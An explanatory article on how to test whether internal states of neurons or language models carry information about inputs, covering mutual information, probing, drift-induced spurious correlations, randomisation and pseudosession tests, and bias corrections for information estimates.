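# Testing whether a system's internal states carry information about external inputs

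## What it means for an internal state to carry information about an input

An internal state is the set of values that an observer measures inside a system at one moment, such as the firing of a neuron, the concentration of a molecule in a cell, or the intermediate numbers that an artificial neural network computes. The state carries information about something outside the system if knowing the state reduces uncertainty about that thing. Neuroscientists, cell biologists and machine-learning researchers test for this mostly with two bodies of theory. Information theory measures, in bits, how strongly a state and an outside variable are related. Signal detection theory covers observers who answer yes or no. It distinguishes their sensitivity, which is how well they tell a signal from its absence, from their criterion, which is how much evidence they need before answering yes.

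Testing is hard because internal states vary even when the input doesn't. Some of the variation comes from the input being tested, and some comes from the system's own dynamics, which include its past, its noise and what it has learned to expect. The observer's method of reading the state also produces some apparent findings.

Neural activity that seems to reflect an animal's own movements can instead carry information about what the animal sees. Studies in mice had found that activity in the visual cortex rises and falls with the animal's fidgeting, even when the movement has nothing to do with the task. Talluri, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Activity in primate visual cortex is minimally driven by spontaneous movements*, looked for the same effect in two macaques. They filmed the animals' faces and bodies, recorded from 900 units (neurons, or small groups of neurons that an electrode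 cannot tell apart), and fitted a model that predicted each unit's firing from the task, the image on the screen and the movements. They then measured how much worse the model predicted firing without the movements. While the monkeys were free to look around, movement helped to predict the firing of 67% of the units. When the monkeys held their gaze on a dot, so that the experimenters knew what image fell on the retina, the share dropped to 5%, though the animals kept fidgeting. Most of the apparent effect of movement had come from changes in what the monkeys saw as they moved their eyes.

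In other cases the problem lies in the reading method. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found, with the standard analysis of the time, spots in its brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures. They had run a very large number of comparisons without correcting for how many they ran. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result in BERT, a language model, using a version with random weights that had learned nothing. The experimenters fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. Several components of its activity correlated with whether the review was favourable, and a probe (a small model trained to predict a property from recorded internal states) did better than chance. The correlations resemble the salmon result and would not be expected to survive a correction for multiple comparisons.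 The probe's success probably has a different explanation. A random network still passes the words along in scrambled form, and the words of a review indicate whether the reviewer liked the film. The state can therefore carry information about sentiment even though the network has not learned what sentiment is.

### Entropy and mutual information

The measure comes from Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), which treated the meaning of messages as irrelevant to the engineering problem of sending them by telegraph or telephone. What mattered was that the actual message is one of a set of possible messages. Similarly, we can only say how much information an internal state carries about an input relative to a set of inputs that could have occurred.

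Entropy measures the uncertainty about a variable $X$ before anyone looks:

$$H(X) = \sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 \frac{1}{p(x)}$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the uncertainty that one yes/no question removes. A coin that lands heads three times in four has 0.81 bits, and a coin with two heads has none. Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about $X$ that remains, on average, once the observer knows a second variable $Y$:

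$$H(X|Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{1}{p(x|y)}$$

Mutual information is the difference between the two, the average reduction in uncertainty:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X|Y)$$

*A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience* (Timme and Lapish, 2018) works through an example with two linked coins. The same numbers can describe a lamp that an experimenter switches on in half of the trials and a neuron that is either active or quiet. Each table cell gives the share of all trials with that combination of lamp and neuron states.

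| | Lamp on | Lamp off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron active | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Neuron quiet | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Before looking at the neuron, the observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about the lamp. If the neuron is active, the lamp is on with probability 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, and the remaining uncertainty is 0.8 × log₂(1/0.8) + 0.2 × log₂(1/0.2) = 0.258 + 0.464 = 0.722 bits. The remaining uncertainty is the same if the neuron is quiet. The mutual information is therefore 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits.

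A neuron that matches the lamp in 80% of trials carries little more than a quarter of a bit about it. Shannon explained why such figures are lower than people expect. If a line sends 1,000 binary symbols a second and garbles 1% of them, it transmits 919 bits per second, rather than the 990 left after subtracting the ten errors. The rate is lower because the receiver does not know which ten symbols are wrong, and that uncertainty removes 0.081 bits per symbol. If the received symbols had nothing to do with the sent ones, half would still be right by chance, so subtracting errors would give a rate of 500 bits per second for a line that transmits no information.

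The measure is symmetric, so the lamp carries exactly as much information about the neuron as the neuron does about the lamp. It ignores the direction of the relation, so a neuron that falls quiet whenever the lamp comes on and fires whenever it goes off still carries the full bit. It also picks up curved and irregular relations that an ordinary correlation misses. Timme and Lapish stress that this generality has a drawback, which is that the measure contains no model of the system. If two neurons share 0.05 bits, their activity is related to some extent, but that value doesn't show whether one excites or inhibits the other. The value also depends on how often the experimenter presents each input, and the channel capacity is the largest value that any choice of input frequencies can give.

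The monkey experiment calls for one more quantity, the information that two variables share once the observer already knows a third:

$$I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) - H(X|Y,Z)$$

Timme and Lapish illustrate this with three magic coins that always land alike. Any two of them share 1 bit of information, but they share none given the third, because it already accounts for what they have in common. Movement and cortical activity were related in much the same way, with the retinal image as the third coin. (Talluri and colleagues measured explained variance rather than bits, but the same reasoning applies.) Conditioning can also create a relation where there was none. If two fair coins are independent and a third shows heads whenever at least one of them does, the first two share no information on their own but share 0.19 bits given the third. An observer who controls for every available variable to remove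 a dependence may therefore introduce a new one.

### What processing can and cannot do to information

A system usually computes its internal state from its input, and a theorem limits what the computation can achieve. Take a photograph of either a cat or a dog. Let $F$ be the animal, $X$ the pixels, and $Z$ a state that a network computes from the pixels alone. The animal can affect the state only by way of the pixels, so for an observer who has the pixels the state adds nothing: $I(F;Z|X) = 0$. The data processing inequality follows:

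$$I(F;Z) \le I(F;X)$$

The information that pixels and state jointly hold about the animal equals both $I(F;X) + I(F;Z|X)$ and $I(F;Z) + I(F;X|Z)$. Since $I(F;Z|X)$ is zero and $I(F;X|Z)$ cannot be negative, $I(F;Z)$ cannot exceed $I(F;X)$. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) applies this argument layer by layer to networks without internal randomness, showing that information about which features belong to which object in a scene cannot increase from the input to the first layer or from any layer to the next.

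What a network learned in training does not let it exceed this limit. That knowledge is stored in the weights, which are the same on every trial and so carry no information about which photograph was shown. The inequality is therefore a useful check. If a state seems to carry more information about a property than the input does, either the estimate is wrong or information about the property reached the state by another route, such as activity left over from the previous trial.

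Processing can nevertheless make information much easier to extract. *Use and usability*, a review by Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), gives the example of seeing a cat. The retina's signals contain the information that the animal is a cat, but no simple decoder could extract it. Later stages of the visual system lose some information and rearrange the rest, until a linear decoder, which only takes a weighted sum of the activity, can identify the object. When measured with a linear decoder, the amount of information can even seem to rise and then fall. In an image classifier that the review cites, a linear decoder recovers the object's pose from the middle layers but not from the input or the output.

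Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that classical information theory gives poor answers about real learning systems because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Their clearest example is the pseudorandom generator used in cryptography, which stretches a short random seed into a long string. The string contains no more Shannon information than the seed, but it looks completely random to any observer who lacks the seed and has realistic computing time. They conclude that computation can create information for such an observer. This is consistent with the theorem that processing cannot add information, because they measure a different quantity. When a reader with limited computing power finds no information in a state, some may still be there. Such a reader may also extract more information from one layer than from the layer before it without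 contradicting the theorem. For states computed from an input, the practical questions are usually which information survives and what kind of reader can extract it.

### How a language model works

Many of the examples in current work involve language models. A language model receives text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its basic training task is to predict the next token. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. Each position in the text has its own running vector, the residual stream, which *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes as a shared communication channel: each component of a layer reads from it, computes something, and adds the result back in. Attention components bring in information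 from earlier positions, while MLP components work on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into logits, one score for each possible next token, and then converts the logits into probabilities. It picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. Attention needs certain vectors, called keys and values, from earlier tokens, and the model caches them to avoid recomputing them. *Cartridges* (2025) points out that when the prompt consists mostly of a document, the cache in effect serves as the model's representation of that document.

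The components pass information to one another by adding vectors to the residual stream, so an experimenter can add one too. A vector added partway through the network changes the input to all later layers. Researchers call this steering.

In this architecture, the data processing inequality limits the information in a layer as a whole, but not in the vector at a single position, because attention keeps bringing in information from other positions. The vector at a question mark initially represents only the question mark, but several layers later it may carry the name of a city from the first line of the prompt. An observer who records only the current token's vector also misses the cache, which holds much of what the model will use at its next step. Since each token the model produces becomes part of its next input, a model a few hundred words into an answer is responding largely to its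 own earlier output.

### Carrying information and representing

Smoke carries information about fire and a thermometer about temperature, and philosophers have long tried to explain mental representation in terms of such cases. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) connects this tradition with probing, since a successful probe shows at least that the activations carry mutual information with the property being probed. The philosophical notion is sometimes stricter than the mathematical one. For the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state can carry the information that the lamp is on only if the lamp is on. Mutual information is an average over many trials, so it can be positive even if the state is sometimes wrong. For example, the neuron in the table is active on a fifth of the dark trials, but its activity still has 0.278 bits of mutual information with the state of the lamp.

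The mathematical notion is far too broad in another respect. A person's heart rate carries information about how excited they are, but few people would say it represents excitement the way a thought does. Mutual information also doesn't distinguish representing something correctly from misrepresenting it. Baker and colleagues describe someone who wears prism glasses that flip the image and so reaches left for an object on the right. We would naturally say that this person's visual system misrepresents where things are, but it carries as much information about the object's position as it would without the glasses.

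Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, adds conditions to close this gap. An internal state R of a system represents a feature if R carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables the system's robust behaviour towards the feature, and R plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman illustrates these conditions with a map of Toronto. The map carries information about the street plan, and its owner can exploit that information to steer a course. Someone who could only use the paper to soak up spilled milk would not be exploiting the information. The map supports robust behaviour because it helps from any starting point in the city. The fourth condition rules out accidental contents. The map also carries information about which inks the printer had in stock, but it does not represent ink, because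 nothing its owner does has to do with ink. Yetman claims that the four conditions together are enough for representation, and leaves open whether each is necessary.

Philosophers disagree about whether to add the possibility of error to the list. In a 2023 paper on language processing that Yetman discusses, Harding requires that a representation be able, at least in principle, to misrepresent, because correct representation should explain success and misrepresentation should explain failure. Yetman replies that an accurate map held upside down produces failure just as reliably, so success and failure depend on how the map is used as well as on the map itself. This seems right about maps, but it leaves Yetman's list without an account of what makes a state wrong, which is the same problem that mutual information has.

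For experiments, the most important distinction is between the first condition and the rest. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) treats "a feature is readable from a state" and "later computation uses it" as separate claims. Probing alone cannot establish the second, which requires an intervention. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe an experiment that tested the two claims in order. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues found a pattern in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that became active when the input mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge in any of several languages or showed it in a picture. The pattern might have represented bridges or famous landmarks in general, so they checked that it was most active only for this bridge. They then forced its activity to ten times the normal maximum. The model began to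 steer every conversation to the bridge, and when asked about its physical form, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

That result rules out the possibility that the pattern accompanies the bridge without affecting anything. It is weaker evidence about what the pattern does at ordinary strength, because no normal input activates it nearly that strongly. Removing a pattern is a natural complementary test, but a null result is also hard to interpret. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that networks often contain several pathways, each sufficient for the same behaviour, so when an experimenter disables one, another takes over and the output does not change.

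## Designing trials so that drift and common causes cannot pass for tracking

The probabilities in the formula for mutual information describe outcomes over many independent trials. Measurements in a recording made over time are rarely independent, because each resembles the one before it. Two slowly drifting systems can therefore seem related when neither influences the other, and the apparent relationship will pass the usual significance tests.

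Meijer (2021) showed in *Neurons in the mouse brain correlate with cryptocurrency price* that drift can pass for tracking. Meijer used public recordings of 40,010 neurons from 58 mice that viewed images with their heads held still, and correlated each neuron's firing rate, in one-minute bins, with the prices of Bitcoin and Ethereum at the same times. At p < 0.05, the correlation was significant for 70.5% of the neurons with Bitcoin and 68.8% with Ethereum. About 5% would be expected by chance, and 4.9% were significant when Meijer replaced the prices with random numbers.

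Running 40,000 tests can produce many false positives by chance, as with the dead salmon. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests, but 34.7% of the neurons were still significant for Bitcoin and 33.9% for Ethereum. The correction assumes that each p-value is right, and here the p-values were far too small. Meijer traced most of the problem to slow trends, because the share of significant neurons dropped sharply after a filter removed the slow component of the prices.

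### Why drifting series appear related

A random walk is the simplest case of drift. Each step adds a random amount, positive or negative, to the running total, so it affects all later values. Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks*, simulated pairs of unrelated walks and computed their distance correlation, a measure that, like mutual information, is zero only if two variables are independent. It averaged about 0.5 for walks of both 50 and 5,000 steps. When they compared the individual steps instead of the running totals, the average fell from 0.24 to 0.03 over the same range. They also proved that the correlation between walks does not shrink towards zero as the walks get longer, so recording for longer doesn't help. The proof covers only distance correlation, but I would expect estimates of mutual information to have the same problem, because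 it comes from the drift in the data rather than from the measure.

Series with a shorter memory than a random walk cause a milder version of the problem. Medrano, Kheddar and Ramdani (2024), in *Assessing time series correlation significance*, give a standard formula for the number of independent observations that $n$ time points are worth when an analyst correlates two series:

$$\nu = \frac{n}{1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\frac{n-k}{n}\,\rho_k\gamma_k}$$

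Here $\rho_k$ and $\gamma_k$ are the correlations of each series with itself $k$ steps later. If both series have a correlation of 0.9 from one step to the next, and it fades geometrically, then 1,000 time points are equivalent to about 105 independent ones. If the correlation is 0.99, they are equivalent to about 11. The formula multiplies $\rho_k$ by $\gamma_k$, so if either series is uncorrelated with its own past, the sum is zero and all 1,000 points count. That is why Meijer's random numbers produced only the expected share of false alarms, although the neurons were drifting as much as before.

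Analysts often try to solve this problem by shuffling the time points of one series many times and recomputing the correlation each time. They use the results as the null distribution, the values expected when source and state are unrelated. Shuffling removes any relation between the series, but it also removes the drift, so the analyst compares a smooth series with jagged ones, which correlate much less with anything. In Meijer's data, 41.5% of neurons still passed this test. Zhu and Xie proved that for long random walks the test almost always rejects independence, at any threshold. In their simulations it did so for 94% of unrelated pairs at 100 steps and for all 300 pairs at 500 steps. Shuffling is useful for other purposes, such as correcting the bias of information estimates, but as a significance test it is valid only if every order of the shuffled points was equally likely.

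Yuan (2023), in *Rigorous and flexible statistical tests for correlations*, explains that if each measurement depends on the previous one, a pair of series amounts to a single trial. Testing it for a relation is like trying to learn from one patient whether diabetes is associated with vision loss. Harris, in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, accordingly defines a correlation between two series as a relation that recurs over repeats of the whole experiment, not one across the time points of a single session. To draw a conclusion from one session, the experimenter must either control the source or make a further assumption.

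### Setting up the trials

The experimenter first specifies the source and the state. For a language model, the source might be which of 50 cities a prompt mentions, and the state might be the activations of one layer at the last token. Fixing both in advance prevents the experimenter from searching every layer, position and property for the combination that happens to look best.

The next step is to set the source at random, by a known rule that does not depend on what the system does. Yuan cites a widely accepted principle that if two variables are dependent, then one causes the other or both have a common cause. Selecting the data badly can also create a dependence. A random draw has no cause that could also act on the state, and the state can't influence it. So if the state depends on the source, the source must have affected the state. The order of the trials should be random too, so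 that no condition falls mainly at the start or end of a session. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* advises "Randomize everything you can", including the pauses between trials, partly because this may allow valid tests of hypotheses that nobody had thought of at the start.

Independent trials are easy to get with language models. If the experimenter draws prompts at random and runs each one separately, with the same weights and an empty cache, nothing carries over from one trial to the next. But tokens within one text are not independent. A thousand tokens from one story about Paris share a topic and a context, so for a question about cities they are closer to one trial than to a thousand.

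The experimenter then fixes the null hypothesis. In its cleanest form, it states that the whole history of the state is independent of the whole history of the source. The test also needs a statistic that measures the strength of the relation, such as a correlation, an estimate of mutual information or a probe's accuracy. In the tests that Harris recommends, a poor statistic can only cause the experimenter to miss a real relation. However, the experimenter cannot use the same data to choose the statistic and to run the test.

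Randomising the source doesn't show how it reached the state, or whether the reader of the state got the answer from somewhere else. For example, a language model that reads another model's activations and also sees the prompt may just be answering from the prompt. The time of recording can also reveal the answer. In a well-known design for decoding images from electroencephalography (EEG), which measures electrical activity through the scalp, people saw 50 images of one class in a row, then 50 of the next, for 40 classes. Researchers trained networks on some of the half-second snippets, tested them on others from the same blocks, and reported accuracies of 83% and higher.

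Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals*, repeated the analysis with ten watermelons. They put electrode caps on the melons, recorded each for more than an hour, and labelled the recordings as if the melons had watched the images. A simple network classified 88.8% of the test snippets correctly, when chance was 2.5%. Because the signal drifted, the network could identify which block a snippet came from, and the block determined the label. In two other designs, several blocks shared a label, and accuracy fell to chance when the researchers tested on whole blocks left out of the training data.

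The melon recordings do not establish how much of the accuracy in people came from drift. Xu and colleagues recount that an earlier group recorded people with both designs and found high accuracy for blocks but chance accuracy for images in random order. Defenders of the block design reply that rapid switching may tire people and weaken their responses. They also found that a classifier could not match recordings from the rest periods to the neighbouring blocks, as it should if drift explained most of the accuracy. Fatigue may well explain part of the drop. But recordings from melons gave a similar accuracy, and melons cannot see, so high accuracy in this design is not evidence that the signal reflects the images.

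In a no-signal control, such as the watermelons, the source cannot have reached the state and everything else stays the same. Such trials rule out drift, the equipment and the system's own activity as explanations for the result. Experiments that inject concepts into a language model's activations include trials without an injection for this reason. Irrelevant-signal trials replace the source with something comparable that should make no difference. An experimenter can run the analysis on an unrelated series, as Meijer did with the prices, to check whether it would find a relation with anything. Or the experimenter can give the system a different input of similar size and timing, to rule out that the state reacts to any disturbance.

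Known-positive trials guard against missing real tracking. Harris added a small multiple of the source to simulated firing rates and checked that each test detected it. Without such a check, a negative result may only mean that the method was too weak.

For artificial networks, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on copies with random weights, such as an untrained BERT. Experimenters can also randomise a single block of layers or use a checkpoint from partway through training. These controls show whether training contributed to a result, but the input still reaches the state. To remove the signal, experimenters have to break the link between inputs and labels. With $B$ control runs of either kind, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so 20 runs can give a p-value below 0.05.

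### Regenerating the input sequence

When the experimenter has drawn the source at random, Harris recommends the pseudosession test:

1. Record the state while presenting a source sequence drawn by the known rule.
2. Compute the statistic for that sequence and the recording.
3. Use the same rule to draw many other sequences, which the system never received.
4. Recompute the statistic for each of these with the original recording, training any probe afresh.
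5. Find the share of all sequences, including the real one, whose statistic is at least as large as the real one's. That share is the p-value.

If the source had no effect, the recording would have been the same whichever sequence the rule had produced. The real sequence would then be no more likely to fit the recording well than any other sequence drawn from the rule. Because the drift stays in the recording, it is as likely to match a regenerated sequence as the real one. The test requires a known rule that doesn't depend on the system's responses, but no assumption about how the state behaves over time.

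Suppose a lamp is off at first in a session of 21 trials, comes on after a randomly chosen trial and stays on. The 20 possible switching points are equally likely, and in the real session the lamp came on after trial 10. The statistic is a neuron's average number of spikes with the lamp on minus its average with the lamp off.

Suppose first that the neuron's firing drifts upward regardless of the lamp, from one spike in trial 1 to two in trial 2 and so on up to 21 in trial 21. It averages 16 spikes with the lamp on and 5.5 with it off, a difference of 10.5. If the experimenter shuffled the trials, only one of the 352,716 possible assignments of trials to lamp on and lamp off would give a difference this large, and the neuron would look like an excellent lamp detector. But with a steady drift, the difference is exactly 10.5 wherever the switch falls. All 20 sequences therefore give the same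 difference, and the p-value is 20/20 = 1.

If the neuron instead fires 5 times in each trial with the lamp off and 10 times with it on, the real sequence gives a difference of 5. The largest difference from any other possible sequence is 4.58, with the switch after trial 9, so the p-value is 1/20 = 0.05. If the neuron also drifts like the first one, every difference rises by 10.5 and the p-value is still 0.05.

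With a single switch, the p-value can never be lower than that. If the experimenter tossed a coin before each trial, there would be more than two million possible sequences, which a computer could sample. When $b$ of $B$ sampled sequences do at least as well as the real one, the p-value is $(b+1)/(B+1)$, so 14 out of 999 would give 0.015. Coin tosses also make every order of a given set of lamp states equally likely, so shuffling the states is a valid test in that design, no matter how much the neuron drifts.

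Findling, Hubert and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making*, used the pseudosession test on recordings from 242 brain regions. Mice reported whether an image appeared on the left or the right, and the probability of "right" switched between 0.2 and 0.8 in unannounced blocks of 20 to 100 trials. The researchers tested which regions carried information about the probability that an ideal observer would infer from the images so far. Both this inferred probability and the recordings changed slowly, so ordinary regression tests were useless. For each session, the researchers generated 1,000 alternative image sequences, computed the ideal observer's estimate for each, and tried to decode it from the real recording. In one example, 160 neurons in a frontal region explained 35% of the variance in the real estimate. Subtracting the median variance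 explained for the generated sequences left 28% (p = 0.001).

By this test, 73 of the 242 regions carried the information at the 5% level, compared with about 12 expected by chance. The source could still have acted indirectly, for instance by changing the animals' posture, which changes neural activity. Findling and colleagues therefore decoded the part of the estimate that body movements did not predict. Regions that predicted the full estimate well tended to predict this part well too, so movement does not seem to explain the result.

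### When the source cannot be randomised

Experimenters can sometimes control a source that at first seems uncontrollable. To test whether neurons track running, for example, Harris suggests an apparatus that makes the animal run at random times. If randomisation is impossible, the experimenter can record repeated sessions and use session permutation. This means computing the statistic between state and source in each session, adding up the results, and then repeating the calculation for every possible reassignment of sources to sessions. If the state and source are really related, the total for the true pairing should stand out from the others.

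Harris advises at least five sessions, which give 120 possible pairings. With four sessions there are only 24, so the true pairing passes at the 5% level only if it scores higher than all the others. Yuan developed a variant for very few repeats and used it on zebrafish data with three. Session permutation assumes that the sessions are independent repeats under the same conditions, and it does not exclude common causes that vary between sessions. If an animal's performance and the quality of the recording both decline from day to day, the two will be correlated across sessions even though neither affects the other.

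A single session can be enough if one of the series is stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour is the same at all times. A stationary series can still drift within one recording, but a trend that recurs in every session, such as animals responding more slowly towards the end, violates the assumption. Harris (2020), in *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series*, measures how strongly the middle stretch of one series is related to the simultaneous stretch of the stationary one, then repeats the measurement with the stationary series shifted by each number of steps up to $N$, both earlier and later. Let $m$ be the number of alignments, including the true one, at which the relation is at least as strong as at the true one. The test rejects independence at level $\alpha$ if $m \le \alpha(N+1)$. With $N = 19$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, $m$ must be 1, so the relation has to be stronger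 at the true alignment than at any of the 38 others.

Harris uses a threshold of 1 in 20 rather than 1 in 39, although this example has 39 alignments, because neighbouring alignments give similar values. An alignment is a peak if it is the strongest within 19 steps on either side. Two peaks must be at least 20 steps apart, so any run of 20 alignments contains at most one. If the series are unrelated, stationarity makes each of the 20 equally likely to be a peak, so the true alignment is a peak with a probability of at most 1/20. Harris also shows that no smaller bound holds for every stationary series.

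Both methods worked on the cryptocurrency data. Session permutation, for which Meijer used 1,000 stretches of prices from other dates, reduced the share of significant neurons to 5.6%, and time-shifting reduced it to 4.2%. Because the p-values were now about right, a standard correction for multiple comparisons could reduce these shares further, to 0.07% and 0% respectively.

Several popular alternatives are less safe. Harris simulated sessions of 200 trials with ten slowly drifting neurons and an unrelated source, which either switched between two values in blocks or drifted continuously. The table gives the share of 1,000 simulations in which each method falsely detected a relation.

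| Method | Source in blocks | Drifting source |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression test | 100% | 100% |
| Cross-validation, test trials picked at random | 100% | 100% |
| Cross-validation, test trials in continuous blocks | 54% | 92% |
| Predicting later trials from earlier ones | 1% | 61% |
| Time-shift test | 2.7% | 2.9% |

The cross-validation figures matter for probes because researchers often treat accuracy on held-out data as sufficient proof of tracking. A probe can exploit drift that extends across both the training and test data.

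The evidence on circular shifting, which moves the end of a series to the beginning to avoid losing data, is mixed. Harris found many false alarms, because the join creates a sudden jump absent from the original series. Liang, Dyson and colleagues (2025) prove in *False positive control in time series coincidence detection* that a version of it keeps false alarms close to the nominal rate if both series are stationary, their memory fades quickly compared with the length of the recording, and the statistic barely changes when a short stretch of data does. These results are compatible, since Harris's simulated drifts lasted for much of a session. Shuffling whole blocks of time points, which *Cross Mutual Information (2025)* uses to test mutual information, should likewise work only when the blocks are long compared with the memory of the series.

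Another option is to model the source of the inputs. In *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, the animals made their own choices, so the experimenters fitted a learning model to each animal's behaviour and used it to generate alternative sequences of choices. This gave about 5% false alarms on simulated neurons. The accuracy of the p-value depends on how well the model matches the source.

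None of these substitutes for randomisation removes a common cause. Harris describes an approximate test for a suspected cause that the experimenter has measured in several sessions. For each pair of sessions, the experimenter uses a linear model to predict the first session's state from the suspected cause in both sessions, then subtracts that prediction from the state. If the remainder correlates more strongly with the first session's source than with the other session's, consistently across pairs, the suspected cause does not account for the whole relation between state and source. The test assumes that the cause affects the state linearly, and it cannot rule out unmeasured causes.

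## Calculating mutual information from counted trials

When the trials are independent, the experimenter first counts how often each response followed each input and puts the counts in a table called a confusion matrix. The response can be the measured state itself, sorted into a few categories such as "no spikes" and "one spike", or a decoder's prediction of the input from that state.

In this invented example, each of 90 prompts mentions Paris, Rome or Cairo, with 30 prompts per city in random order. A probe predicts the city from the language model's activations.

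| City in the prompt | Probe answers Paris | Probe answers Rome | Probe answers Cairo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 20 | 8 | 2 | 30 |
| Rome | 8 | 20 | 2 | 30 |
| Cairo | 2 | 2 | 26 | 30 |
| Total | 30 | 30 | 30 | 90 |

The simplest way to get from counts to bits is the plug-in estimator, which uses the observed frequencies $\hat p$ in place of the unknown probabilities:

$$\hat I = \sum_{s,r} \hat p(s,r)\,\log_2 \frac{\hat p(s,r)}{\hat p(s)\,\hat p(r)}$$

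Here $s$ is the input and $r$ the response. The formula is equivalent to the difference between two entropies, but it is easier to apply to a table:

1. Find each cell's share of all trials. A cell with 20 trials has 20/90 = 0.222.
2. Find the share it would have if city and answer were unrelated, which is the row's share times the column's share. Here that is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 for every cell, or 10 trials.
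3. Divide the observed share by the expected one and take the logarithm. Cells with 20, 26, 8 and 2 trials have ratios of 2, 2.6, 0.8 and 0.2, and logarithms of 1, 1.38, −0.32 and −2.32.
4. Multiply each logarithm by the cell's observed share and add up the results.

The two cells with 20 trials together contribute 0.444 bits, and the cell with 26 contributes 0.398. The cells with 8 trials together take away 0.057, and those with 2 take away 0.206. The total is 0.58 bits, out of a possible log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits.

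### Accuracy and information

The probe is right in 66 of the 90 trials, or 73%. Another probe could be right equally often but spread its errors evenly, with 22 correct answers and 4 of each wrong answer in every row. Its answers would carry only 0.48 bits. Most of the first probe's errors confuse Paris with Rome, so even its wrong answers help rule out Cairo.

The gap can be much larger. Suppose a reader has nine labels and always gives the next label on the list instead of the right one. It scores 0%, but its answers transmit log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits, the most that nine equally frequent labels allow, because anyone who knows the rule can recover the input every time. Conversely, if a lamp is on in 90% of trials, a reader that always answers "on" is 90% accurate but transmits no information. Mutual information depends on whether different inputs lead to different answers, even if those answers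 don't match the experimenter's labels.

A confusion matrix usually understates how much information the state carries about the input. Paninski (2003), in *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information*, points out that sorting states into categories can only lose information, by the data processing inequality. The mutual information between input and category is therefore a lower bound on the mutual information between input and state. This holds for the true values when the categories are chosen before seeing the data, but the plug-in estimate of the bound can still be far too high.

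### Why too few trials inflate the estimate

In the smallest possible experiment, a lamp is on in one trial and off in the other, and a neuron fires or stays quiet at random. Half the time the neuron does the same thing in both trials, and the plug-in estimate is 0 bits. The other half of the time it fires in only one trial, so its response seems to track the lamp perfectly, and the estimate is 1 bit. The estimate averages 0.5 bits, although the neuron's firing is unrelated to the lamp.

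Larger tables have the same problem in a milder form. Even if input and response are unrelated, chance puts more trials than expected in some cells and fewer in others. The plug-in estimate can't be negative and is zero only if every cell matches its expected count exactly, so these deviations never cancel out.

The size of the error depends on how sharply each entropy term, $-p\ln p$, curves downward, which is given by its second derivative, $-1/p$. Over $N$ trials, the observed frequency of a category fluctuates around its true value $p$ with variance $p(1-p)/N$. This makes the average of the estimated term fall below its true value by about half the variance times $1/p$, which is $(1-p)/2N$. Because the probabilities sum to one, these shortfalls add up to $(m-1)/2N$ over $m$ categories, in natural units (nats).

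Mutual information is the entropy of the inputs plus the entropy of the responses minus the entropy of the pairs. With $S$ inputs and $R$ responses there are $SR$ pairs, so the pairs have the largest shortfall. Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, combines the three errors in this way. Dividing by ln 2 to convert to bits gives:

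$$\text{bias} \approx \frac{(SR-1)-(S-1)-(R-1)}{2N\ln 2} = \frac{(S-1)(R-1)}{2N\ln 2}$$

For the three cities, the bias is 4/(180 × 0.693) = 0.03 bits, and the corrected estimate is 0.55 bits. For nine labels and nine answers that are unrelated, the formula gives a bias of 0.51 bits at 90 trials and 0.05 bits at 900. The formula is only a first approximation, and with 90 trials for 81 cells, the average plug-in estimate is about 0.6 bits if all labels and answers are equally likely.

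The bias also distorts comparisons. If two neurons each have $R$ possible responses, the pair has $R^2$ joint responses, so the estimate for the pair is much more biased than the estimate for either neuron. Without a correction, the pair can seem to carry information that neither neuron carries alone. Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions*, simulated neurons with more overlapping information than information available only from the pair. With few trials, the uncorrected estimates reversed that order.

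### Four ways to correct it

The first-order formula counts every cell of the table, including cells that can never fill. In *Analytical estimates of limited sampling biases in different information measures*, Panzeri and Treves (1996) give a more general version:

$$\text{bias} \approx \frac{1}{2N\ln 2}\left[\sum_s R_s - R - (S-1)\right]$$

$R_s$ is the number of different responses that can occur with input $s$. If every response can follow every input, the general formula reduces to the simpler one. For the reader that always gives the next label, each of the nine inputs has only one possible response, so at 90 trials the general formula gives a bias of −0.06 bits. The estimate is slightly low because randomly drawn labels don't come up equally often. The simpler formula would subtract 0.51 bits from this estimate, which was already almost right.

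$R_s$, the number of possible responses to an input, is unknown. Counting only the responses that occurred underestimates it, and counting every response category overestimates it. Panzeri and Treves therefore estimate $R_s$ as the number of possible responses that would be expected to fill as many categories as the data did. In simulations of neurons with 16 inputs and 16 response categories, the raw estimate of the information needed about 256 trials per input before its bias was as small as the few per cent of information lost by sorting responses into categories. With their correction, about 16 trials per input were enough.

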